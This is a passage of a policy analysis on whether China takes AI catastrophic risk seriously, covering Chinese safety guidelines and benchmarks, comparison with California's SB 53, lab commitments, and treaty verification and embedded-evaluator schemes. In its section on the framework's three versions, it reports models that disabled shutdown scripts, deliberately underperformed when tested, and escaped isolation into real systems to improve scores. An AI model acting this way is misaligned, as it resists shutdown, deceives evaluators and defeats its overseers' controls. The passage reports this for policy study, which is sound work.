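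This argument is legitimate. A rival can be sincere about one danger and still be threatening in other ways, and many people supported nuclear deterrence without thinking that Soviet leaders wanted a nuclear war. But a hawk who reasons this way should not present Chinese insincerity as the reason for seeking a lead. China's sincerity would then matter mainly for how to use the lead, including how much of it to give up by slowing down and whether a pact is worth pursuing.

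Chinese conduct could still change how far Amodei's rule allows democracies to slow down. The rule allows them to slow by as much as they lead, so a Chinese slowdown would give them room to slow further, whatever its motive. A verifiable Chinese limit on training would matter to him even if Beijing had adopted it to save electricity. A hawk who holds this view would watch the size of the gap, which is easier to observe than a government's motives.

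Bauschard points out that the gap is hard to measure. He agrees that the United States should keep pace with China, but asks which capability the lead is in, how large it must be, how long it must last and what it would let one side do to the other. China might, for example, have better robots while the United States has better models. Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months answers this only in part, because it covers the intelligence of models but not manufacturing or energy, where Chhabra himself thinks China is ahead. Without an agreed measure, a hawk can always conclude that the lead is still too small.

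Bauschard's other objection is that an overwhelming American lead might make China think its time to act is running out. He cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to AGI might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort. Pulling ahead of China is more dangerous the more decisive Beijing thinks AI will be. Hawks therefore need to know what Chinese leaders believe to judge the risks of pursuing a lead, even though they can defend the goal without that knowledge.

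The Astral Codex Ten essay offers a different kind of fallback, arguing that if safety laws add only 1 or 2% to the cost of training, the United States can afford them even if China does nothing. The case for modest domestic rules would then hold whatever we learn about Beijing. The same argument would not support a long pause, which costs far more.

### Whether self-interest is enough for cooperation advocates

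Advocates also have a fallback argument, which is that an AI catastrophe would hurt China too, so Beijing has a selfish reason to help prevent one. The researcher on safety policies argued similarly that cheap precautions serve the party's own interests. The campaign group PauseAI makes the same argument for a treaty, writing in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten that a pause with sufficient enforcement "should be something that China will want to see as well".

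Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worked this argument out most carefully. They begin with a game that represents how supporters of racing see the world. Each country chooses to race or to hold back, and a higher number means a better outcome for that country. They then lower the value of racing because it raises the risk of catastrophe and because the winner might not achieve complete dominance.

| Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
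|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as its supporters see it | 4 | 2 |
| Race, after the authors' corrections | 3 | 1 |

On the supporters' numbers, racing is better whatever the rival does, since it yields 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two selfish players both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. On the corrected numbers, racing and holding back both yield 3 against a rival that holds back, so the paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

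The correction achieves less than it seems to. Racing still does better if the rival races, and never does worse. A country that took its rival's choice as given would therefore race if it saw even a slight chance that the rival would. The case for restraint depends on the authors' further claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. The corrected numbers allow a rough calculation of how much less likely:

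value of racing = 3 − 2 × (chance the rival races if one races)

value of holding back = 3 − 3 × (chance the rival races if one holds back)

Holding back is better only if it cuts the chance that the rival races by more than a third, for example from 60% to below 40%. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, so the exact fraction means little. But the self-interest argument clearly depends on how strongly China's decisions respond to American restraint. If Beijing is equally likely to race either way, the argument fails on these numbers.

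Beijing's choice in the game also depends on how likely its leaders think a catastrophe is. The corrections reflect the paper's estimate of the danger. A Chinese leader who thought the danger small would see something closer to the original game, and would then have a self-interested reason to race. An advocate who appeals to a shared interest in avoiding catastrophe can therefore drop the assumption that Beijing is altruistic or trustworthy, but still has to show that its leaders think a catastrophe is likely enough to matter.

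A treaty with inspections can remove some of this burden. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI drafted an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. They made verification central because the parties do not trust each other. Like Wagman's pact, their plan does not depend on the reliability claim. It therefore requires much less of the goodwill that MIRI's list of promising signals is meant to document, but it still requires China's consent.

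Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also considered what to do if cooperation fails. They write that deterrence would deserve particular attention if substantial evidence showed that a rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else, and others had little ability to limit the danger. In the form of deterrence they discuss, countries threaten to sabotage or even attack each other's most advanced AI projects. They are unsure whether this would reduce or increase the risk of war. Strong evidence that China was racing could therefore move them from cooperation towards threats while leaving them opposed to an American race, a conclusion few hawks would draw from the same evidence.

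## Binding safety rules for Chinese frontier labs

A government that feared an AI catastrophe could order its own labs to test for the danger without signing a treaty or trusting a rival. By December 2026, official Chinese bodies had written a good deal about catastrophic AI risk but had imposed few binding requirements on the country's labs to address it. The binding rules deal mostly with what models may tell the public. Hawks and cooperation advocates can both use the gap between these writings and the binding rules to support their views, but how much it proves depends on the legal force of each document.

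### Legal force

Chinese laws and formal regulations bind companies, and officials can punish companies that break them. Guidelines cannot create penalties, because China's Administrative Penalty Law reserves that power for laws and formal regulations. A national standard whose number begins with "GB/T" is only a recommendation, but it matters when regulators use it to decide whether a product passes a compulsory review. A voluntary pledge depends on a company's concern for its reputation and its wish to stay on good terms with officials.

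| Instrument | Date | Status | Treatment of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Regulation | Not part of the required tests |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Guideline | Weapons, loss of control, self-improving AI |
| Basic security requirements, GB/T 45654-2025 | April 2025 | Recommended standard | Outside its five areas of risk |
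| Revised Cybersecurity Law | October 2025 | Law | General clause on AI risk, no new duty |
| AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 | February 2026 | State-backed test | Deception, loss of control, dangerous misuse |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Guideline | "Operational loss of control" |
| Industry ministry's new benchmark | Begun July 2026 | Test in preparation | None named |
| Faster AI legislation | Announced 3 November 2026 | Plan | Unknown |
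| Company safety commitments | December 2024, July 2025 | Voluntary pledge | Misuse in "frontier fields", since 2025 |

The revised Cybersecurity Law is the only statute in the table, and it adds the least. Its new clause on AI introduced no new legal requirements, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, reviewed most of the instruments in the table up to late 2025 and concluded that they mainly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophe.

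### Three versions of the safety framework

Chinese officials discuss catastrophe most fully in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has published a version every September since 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The first two versions treated loss of control as a future possibility, and the second added that it might follow a sudden leap in an AI's intelligence, as The Straits Times reported.

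According to Sheehan and Singer, the countermeasures proposed in the 2025 version include circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and a recommendation that developers keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training. That version also added a scheme for grading AI systems by their intelligence, use and scale of use, which regulators of particular industries could adapt.

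TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) moved from forecasting events to reporting them. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, models that deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of isolation and entered real computer systems to improve their scores. It also warns in its preface that AI is beginning to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether it will outpace their ability to foresee and control it.

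The principles that go with these warnings are mild. They call for research into shared norms on catastrophic risk and prompt measures against dangers to human survival, but they also make innovation and development the "first priority". The list of risks includes a trade grievance about countries that use export controls to cut off chips and software, a few pages from the material on deceptive models.

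According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September at the opening of national cybersecurity week. A year earlier, Sheehan and Singer took the previous version's release at the same event as a sign that it was meant for Chinese officials and developers. The event takes place every year, so the 2026 release date probably had little to do with Xi's summit with Trump. Still, the summit was due within a fortnight, which gives a sceptic some reason to suspect a diplomatic purpose.

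A guideline can still influence companies. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can measure a company against the framework even though it is not mandatory law. He added that companies that follow it may win more trust from customers. Neither pressure would necessarily stop a lab with a strong commercial reason to release a model.

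Guidance can also turn into firmer rules, and Sheehan and Singer expect this to happen much faster in China than in the United States. Four months after the first framework, TC260 drafted a list of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after the second framework, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. By October 2025 the finished standards included some on labelling AI-generated content, a subject related to the party's older concerns.

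Standards on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, may come next. A report from the standards body, described in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, proposed eight standards and prioritised six for the following one to two years. The report dealt mainly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. It also proposed limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would be useful against loss of control whether or not the drafters intended that.

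Each of the framework's three versions is more specific than the last, and together they are fair evidence that Chinese technical officials believe in catastrophic risk. They are weaker evidence about what the leadership would give up. AI Safety in China reported that, in late 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that very advanced AI might escape control but ranked the problem a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. A speaker in ChinaTalk's May 2026 discussion *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought Beijing had raised AI safety for discussion but had not made up its mind about it.

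### Agent guidelines, benchmarks and a promised law

The May 2026 guidelines turned some of these principles into instructions. The internet regulator and other bodies told developers to get better at discovering, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They also called for users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The phrase could cover an agent that deletes the wrong files as well as one that resists shutdown.

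Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment sees these steps as part of a gradual approach. In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), she argues that Beijing began with a register of algorithms in 2022 and has shifted this year from regulating what AI says to what it does. If she is right, a binding duty on loss of control is most likely to appear in rules for AI agents, since those rules already cover an AI's actions.

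Two bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology produced benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, in 2026. In February the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the ministry's think tank, added a "frontier safety" section to an existing benchmark. The section covers deception, loss of control, models' self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields, according to AI Safety in China.

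In July another of the ministry's institutes began recruiting companies and experts to build a separate benchmark to help industry comply with the rules. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that it will test content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, covering 31 risks in five categories. The standard GB/T 45654-2025 also has 31 risks in five areas, so the institute is probably building a better test for the existing list. If so, the ministry's think tank was testing for loss of control while its compliance project left the subject out. The benchmark was unfinished, so its designers could still add to it.

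The strongest hint of binding rules came on 3 November 2026. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, told a press conference that the government would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. 凤凰网's *美媒：中国正在给狂奔的人工智能装上“安全阀* (2026) reported that developers and operators would have to strengthen risk management and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Transition periods would ease the burden on companies, and regulatory sandboxes would let firms in each industry experiment under supervision.

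This was firmer than what Chinese officials had said in August, when Sun Xiaobo of the Foreign Ministry told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. But it was still only a promise, and the State Council, China's cabinet, had earlier listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 and then dropped it. Experts' drafts were circulating in mid-October 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, but these have no official standing. The government does not appear to have published its own draft by early December.

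When a text appears, its scope will matter more than its title. Standards for the whole life of a system could cover training and use inside the company, where a dangerous model may do harm before any customer sees it. They could equally require only better record-keeping for training data.

### Tests before release

China's Interim Measures of 2023 already require companies to register any model that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and to pass a security assessment before releasing it to the public. The company must show that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects people's rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable.

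GB/T 45654-2025 turns these aims into measurable criteria. A February 2024 document that preceded the standard shows the kind of criteria involved. In it, TC260 asked companies for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and for acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample. For questions the model should refuse, it set a minimum refusal rate of 95%.

A hawk can argue that Beijing knows how to keep a model off the market and has chosen to use that power for politics. Officials already check whether a chatbot will criticise the party, so China can't claim that it lacks the means to regulate its labs. The same officials could also ask for proof that the chatbot won't help someone make a nerve agent. They have had the procedure since 2023 and the warnings since 2024.

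Cooperation advocates can reply that the hard part is creating a procedure for approving model releases, and that China already has one. Compliance Week's *China's “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) makes this point in its headline. Mythos is an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Zhang and colleagues also think that regulators could build on the existing assessments, and that the numerical thresholds show officials are willing to set detailed requirements for models. The United States federal government has no comparable licence that it could withhold.

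Both arguments are sound, but the advocate's is about what Beijing could do, while the hawk's is about what it has wanted to do so far. The priority claim is about what Beijing has wanted, and the hawk has the stronger argument on it. Beijing could add tests for catastrophic risks to a procedure its companies already follow, so leaving them out is better evidence of its priorities than it would be if China had no testing system.

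The inference is limited because content tests are much easier than tests for dangerous abilities. An official can read a model's answer about Tiananmen Square and judge it at once, but finding out whether a model gives a novice real help with a pathogen requires biologists, careful experiments and some agreement on what counts as help. Sheehan and Singer describe the science of measuring such abilities as immature in China and elsewhere, though CAICT's February benchmark suggests that this obstacle is shrinking.

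The other limit is that officials may have thought the danger was distant, as the state-affiliated think tank did, rather than knowingly putting growth first. This explanation has become less plausible since September 2026, when TC260 itself described models breaking into real systems. If the compulsory tests still don't cover such behaviour at the end of 2027, it will be harder to attribute the omission to a sincere belief that the danger is distant.

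The Interim Measures also apply only to services offered to the public, so a lab can train a model and use it internally without passing the existing assessment. Adding a test for catastrophic risks to this assessment would guard against misuse by customers but do much less about a model that escapes from its developer's computers.

### SB 53 and the Chinese rules

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the usual benchmark for a modest frontier safety law. The researcher mentioned earlier thought a Chinese equivalent would make American leaders take Beijing's concern more seriously. The table compares the Californian and Chinese systems duty by duty.

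| Duty | California, SB 53 | China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety policy | Large frontier developers must publish one and follow it | No duty; companies may publish one voluntarily |
| Dangerous-capability tests | The policy must explain how the developer assesses weapons assistance, cyberattacks and evasion of control | Compulsory tests cover content, fairness and reliability; catastrophic tests appear only in guidelines and benchmarks |
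| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Compulsory reporting under rules that were not written for AI catastrophe |
| Whistleblower protection | Covers staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or inside the company | The Interim Measures let users complain to regulators but have no clause protecting lab staff |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation, sought by the state's attorney general | Regulators can punish breaches of the Interim Measures and suspend a service; guidelines carry no penalties |

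California requires more of its labs on catastrophic risk in every row, though the gap is narrow on incident reports. However, the Chinese system is stricter in one respect, because regulators can keep a model from the public, but not yet on the ground that it might cause a catastrophe. SB 53 gives California no power to approve a model before release, so a developer that publishes a policy, follows it and reports its incidents can launch any model.

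SB 53 also leaves each company to write its own policy, and the quality varies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published policies in four areas. The median score was 20% for risk governance, 21% for risk treatment, 17% for risk analysis and 16% for risk identification. The highest score in each area fell between 39% and 75%. The paper also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. A Chinese law that copied SB 53 might therefore produce policies with little substance, as the American approach partly has.

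A whistleblower clause may not be a demanding test for a one-party state, even though it looks like one. SB 53 protects reports to the authorities and within the company, not to newspapers. Beijing would lose little by letting engineers report their employers to a regulator, and it would gain another way to supervise powerful firms. Requiring labs to publish their safety policies would be a harder test, since foreigners and Chinese citizens could compare what a lab promised with what it did.

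A Chinese version of SB 53 would remove a real difference between the two countries and weaken Anthropic's complaint about safety practices. It would be only moderate evidence for the priority claim, because a government mainly interested in looking responsible could also pass such a law. Compliance would cost large companies little, and the state would not have to stop anything.

### What the companies have promised and done

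Seventeen companies, including Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance, made the December 2024 commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards, and set up ways of handling vulnerabilities and other risks. The promises are so broad that a company that tested only for political content could claim to have kept most of them.

The second round, in July 2025, was more relevant because it asked signatories to strengthen their assessment of misuse "in frontier fields". Five companies that had not signed the first version joined. According to *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (汪, 2025), CAICT planned to promote compliance through disclosure and testing. If a state body published which signatories had kept their commitments, outsiders would have something to check.

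DeepSeek did not join the second round, but Zhang and colleagues cite a report that it had tested its models for frontier risks, including self-replication and cyberattacks, without publishing the results. If the report is right, DeepSeek may have done more testing than some companies that signed. Whether a company signed is therefore a poor guide to its conduct, and unpublished tests cannot reassure anyone outside the company.

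By late 2025, the three Chinese companies that joined the Seoul commitments of 2024, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI, had not published the frontier safety policies they had promised. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published at about that time by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies. The list includes South Korea's Naver and the Emirati company G42, but no Chinese developer.

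Of the three, Z.ai came closest to making progress in 2026. Concordia AI reported in September that Z.ai was releasing its GLM-5.3 model in stages. A staged release is a sensible precaution because it lets a developer find problems while few people have access. It does not fulfil the Seoul commitment, which requires a company to say in advance what test result would make it hold a model back.

Other labs changed more visibly that autumn. ByteDance's research unit, Seed, set up an alignment and preparedness team and began a worldwide search for ten researchers (AsiaOne, *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive*, 2026). A Chinese newspaper described Seed as the country's first frontier lab with such a department, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). By 1 December, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke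 thought it was becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a side issue (*The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

Ten recruits would be a large addition, since CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, estimated that the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. Citing conversations with lab employees, they report that managers want senior researchers to work on capabilities and that companies widely consider slower development too costly. CMLKevin and Sun run a Chinese safety community and were seeking partners and donations, so they had reason to stress the shortage, but their account is consistent with the thin record of published tests.

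Moonshot made the most concrete sacrifice. When it released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, it said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. A Concordia AI brief of 29 October described the change as curbing cyber offence. Hacking skill also helps engineers find and repair weaknesses in their own software, so the removal probably made the model somewhat less useful for legitimate work.

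The method suits a company that publishes its weights, as Moonshot did with this model on 4 November. TC260 warns that users can remove or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms and that the developer cannot then repair every copy. Teaching a model material it never learned is harder than removing its refusals, although a skilled group could still train it on cyberattacks. Sheehan and Singer's account of the 2025 framework shows that officials had recommended much the same technique for weapons data, but no binding rule required Moonshot to use it for hacking data.

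Moonshot's decision is good evidence that one leading lab will give up some of a model's abilities for safety, but weaker evidence about Beijing. Moonshot may have acted because its staff were worried, because foreign customers were, or because officials feared that a freely available hacking model would endanger China's own networks. The last motive would be real concern about AI, but officials who had it could still want to build the strongest possible model for the state's own use.

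### A rule that would separate the two readings

The most informative event would be Chinese regulators delaying a model from a leading lab, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, because it had failed a test for catastrophic risk. The delay would have to hurt the company's business, for instance by letting a rival launch first. A government that cared only about its image would seldom do this, since it would set back a national champion and publicize a weakness in Chinese technology.

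An unexplained delay would show nothing new, because Chinese officials can already hold models back over political content. They might also keep a powerful model from the public for strategic reasons, such as reserving a hacking system for the security services, and Beijing tightened its export controls on AI in October 2026. Outsiders would need to know which test the model failed and what the lab had to fix before release.

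An order to delay a model's release would mostly be evidence that Beijing takes misuse seriously. An order to stop training or internal use until the lab had solved the problem would be a stronger sign of concern about loss of control, because it would slow China's own progress and not only its sales. It would bear directly on the priority claim. Neither order would give much support to the reliability claim, which concerns what China would do when nobody was watching.

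A law without enforcement would not show whether hawks or cooperation advocates are right, and it could eventually count against Beijing. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Chinese leaders would give up some progress for safety. To use invented figures, such leaders would have a 60% chance of passing a catastrophic-risk law, and leaders who would give up nothing would have a 40% chance of passing it because it looks good abroad. Passage of the law would then raise the observer's estimate from 50% to 60%.

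Suppose a leading lab's model then fails the test, and the first kind of government would delay its release half the time and the second kind one time in twenty. A delay would raise the estimate from 60% to about 94%. If officials let the model through, the estimate would fall to about 44%, lower than before the law existed. An observer who changed their mind when the law passed would have done so too early, because most of the information comes from enforcement.

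That calculation holds only if outsiders learn that a model failed. If regulators publish nothing, several years without a reported failure could mean that every model was safe, that the tests were too easy, or that officials ignored the results. A useful law would therefore require labs or testers to disclose which models they tested, for which dangers, and what they found. Wang Ruomeng's promise that developers will disclose safety risks and incidents could lead to such a requirement. Hawks and advocates could look for it in the first official draft, before any model could have failed.

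## Acceptance of outside inspections

Even a strict Chinese safety law would leave foreigners dependent on what Chinese regulators chose to publish. Outside inspectors could check for themselves, but they might also learn commercial and military secrets. A government that did not fear an AI catastrophe would have little reason to run that risk, so China's acceptance of inspectors could be good evidence of concern. A refusal is harder to interpret, because a government worried about AI might still refuse for fear of spying.

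### Five forms of inspection

Inspection can range from exchanging a list of addresses to letting an outside researcher work inside the lab. The table orders the main forms by how much the host would reveal.

| Form | What it would reveal | Secrets it would expose | Claim that acceptance would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres | Location, size and stated purpose of known sites | Targets for sabotage or sanctions | None strongly |
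| Chip counts | Total capacity for training AI | Factory output, reserves, smuggled chips | Priority |
| Remote monitoring | Whether chips are training new models or running old ones | Workloads, and perhaps a way into the network | Priority |
| Site visits | Whether equipment and its use match the declarations | Data-centre design, military work | Priority, and some support for reliability if inspectors choose the sites |
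| Embedded evaluators | Training methods, test results, incidents and company decisions | Algorithms, model designs, plans | Belief and priority |

A government gives up little secrecy by listing its data centres, since satellites can already photograph large buildings and their power lines. The list also gives no information about sites the government leaves off.

Chip counts would disadvantage China more than the United States, though they sound almost as harmless. An accurate count would reveal how many working chips Chinese factories produce and any American chips that had reached the country in breach of export controls. Washington could use both facts to tighten the controls, so China's acceptance of a count would be fair evidence for the priority claim.

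Remote monitoring relies on devices attached to the chips or built into them, and the host has to trust that these devices only monitor. There is little such trust between China and the United States. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned the model internally. Washington had restricted imports of Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power equipment on security grounds.

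On routine visits, inspectors go to sites the host has declared. In a challenge inspection, they go at short notice to a site they suspect. A government that planned to cheat would resist challenge inspections most, so accepting them comes closer to supporting the reliability claim than accepting any other kind of inspection.

Embedded evaluators would learn most about whether a company takes the danger seriously. A lab that invites outsiders to look for signs of loss of control probably thinks the risk is real. But evaluators who know DeepSeek's models thoroughly might know nothing about a military project in another province, so they could not replace chip counts or site visits in checking a treaty.

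### A draft treaty with intrusive inspections

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) combines most of these methods in one treaty. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit is low by recent standards, since DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew wide attention in early 2025, took about four times as many operations.

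The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, or their equivalent outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A rough calculation shows why the number is so small. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve half of that:

16 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵ = 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

At that speed, a hidden cluster of 16 chips would pass the lower threshold in about two weeks but take about four years to reach the ceiling. A hidden cluster of 1,600 chips would reach the ceiling in two weeks. Inspectors could therefore tolerate missing a few small clusters, but not one of 1,600 chips, which would cost around $50 million.

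To find existing chips, the coalition would combine supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, power-use data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Inspectors would then check whether the chips in monitored sites were running existing models or training new ones. At first, they would have continuing physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues hope tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would later allow fewer visits and more permitted uses.

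The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, which let a developer train a more capable model with the same number of operations. Interviews and whistleblowers would help enforce this restriction. Beijing might find it harder to accept than chip monitoring, especially if foreign officials questioned Chinese scientists about their work.

The United States and China would be the first members of the executive council, and each could do its own verification. Beijing would therefore not have to trust an American-led inspectorate, but American verifiers would get closer to Chinese secrets.

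China would give up a great deal by accepting the whole package. A hawk could still argue that Beijing had signed only to hold America back, since Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty cedes the American lead. China's consent to inspectors would be better evidence of concern about AI catastrophe than its consent to the ban, because inspectors would expose Chinese secrets whether or not America lost its lead. Even so, a government that badly wanted to halt its rival might tolerate inspectors to get the ban.

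The draft sets out stages leading to the full agreement but concedes that the political will for it does not yet exist. If governments ever tried the early stages, observers would learn more from where Beijing balked than from its opinion of the finished treaty.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedding outside evaluators in AI companies does not require a treaty. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He described this as the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

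A team from the research group METR had started work by mid-October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication but can require METR to remove information in categories fixed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

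METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, shows how much a company can still withhold. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, White (2026), replying for Anthropic on 4 December, declined to provide the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

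OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research, one of the four, has six people at OpenAI for four months. It may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. METR's first alignment assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

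Anthropic's named evaluators include no Chinese organisation, so China would roughly match it if a Chinese body such as CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, placed assessors inside DeepSeek. Foreigners would learn less from this than from METR's work, because the Chinese state can control what CAICT publishes. A Western team inside DeepSeek would be much more convincing, but no American lab appears to have offered a Chinese team similar access.

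Hawks can fairly point out that two leading American companies have let in outside inspectors and that no leading Chinese lab is known to have done the same. A hawk might dismiss a Chinese assessment that had most of its best evidence removed, but readers of METR's assessments have the same problem.

### How ready the tools are

Inspectors could compare lists of data centres and count chips with existing methods. Showing what a chip has computed without exposing the model is much harder. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes the science of verification as "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

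The recommendations of IFP, a Washington think tank, give a good idea of what is missing. IFP wants a consortium of government and industry to build prototypes, shared hardware for testing them, prizes for inventors, and one fully verifiable data centre. It also asks the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

Embedded evaluation is further along because it relies mainly on people, but its rules aren't settled either. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

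If Washington asked China to install untested monitoring devices, Beijing could decline for technical reasons that American engineers might share. A proposal to develop the devices together would be a better early test. amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that such tools would let the two countries slow down without naive trust. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the security risk of cooperation varies by area. Engineers could test monitoring devices on old chips running public models and reveal very little. If Beijing refused even that, it could not easily cite the need to protect secrets.

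### Chinese positions on verification

Beijing does not appear to have said publicly whether it would accept inspections of its AI projects. Reuters reported in The Straits Times in September 2026 that China had not proposed the kind of independent monitors inside companies that Anthropic advocates. China's standards let developers commission third-party safety assessments and include a role for outside bodies and security researchers in testing and auditing open models. This falls well short of embedding evaluators in companies, because a developer that commissions an assessment can usually decide what the assessor sees.

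Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's permission, a form of access that leading American labs mostly withhold. But the weights don't show how the lab trained the model, what it hasn't released, or how it uses AI internally. Chinese labs also have commercial reasons for publishing weights, so the practice is poor evidence of concern about catastrophe.

Chinese scholars have been more forthcoming than officials. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a response to an Anthropic report published that June, doubts that anyone could verify a pause. Nuclear programmes have missile silos and other large facilities that inspectors can see, whereas a company could covertly train a model in a private data centre or improve its algorithms without any outward sign. The paper finds no uniform standards for verification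 and no independent body to carry it out. It also suggests that Anthropic's plans to go public might have influenced its call for a pause.

Scher and colleagues have a good answer to doubts about verification at data centres. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, and inspectors could trace these chips. The Fudan University analysis makes a stronger case on algorithms, which need no large building and which the treaty would police partly through interviews. A Chinese expert can therefore doubt that verification would work without wanting to evade it.

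Xiao, deputy director of an international security centre at Tsinghua University, suggests starting with smaller steps, including a joint technical working group, common methods for evaluating models, incident reporting and emergency contacts between agencies. She does not mention inspections. She says Beijing had not yet set out a clear public agenda for the AI dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in May. Her proposals are sensible, but they would expose few secrets, so a government could accept them just as easily if it were unconcerned about AI catastrophe.

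The choice of inspectors also matters. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), whose contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, CAICT and several foreign universities, calls for a global system centred on the United Nations. It criticises export controls as part of a "zero-sum game mindset" that makes countries less willing to cooperate. A Chinese preference for UN inspectors over American ones would be equally consistent with sincere concern and a wish to reduce American influence.

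The fear that inspections would help to contain China has some basis. Like Amodei, IFP supports both talks with China and export controls. It wants tighter controls and better intelligence on foreign AI. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that Washington would use an inspector's chip count to decide which controls to tighten. The official could also point to 1999 reports in American newspapers that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications.

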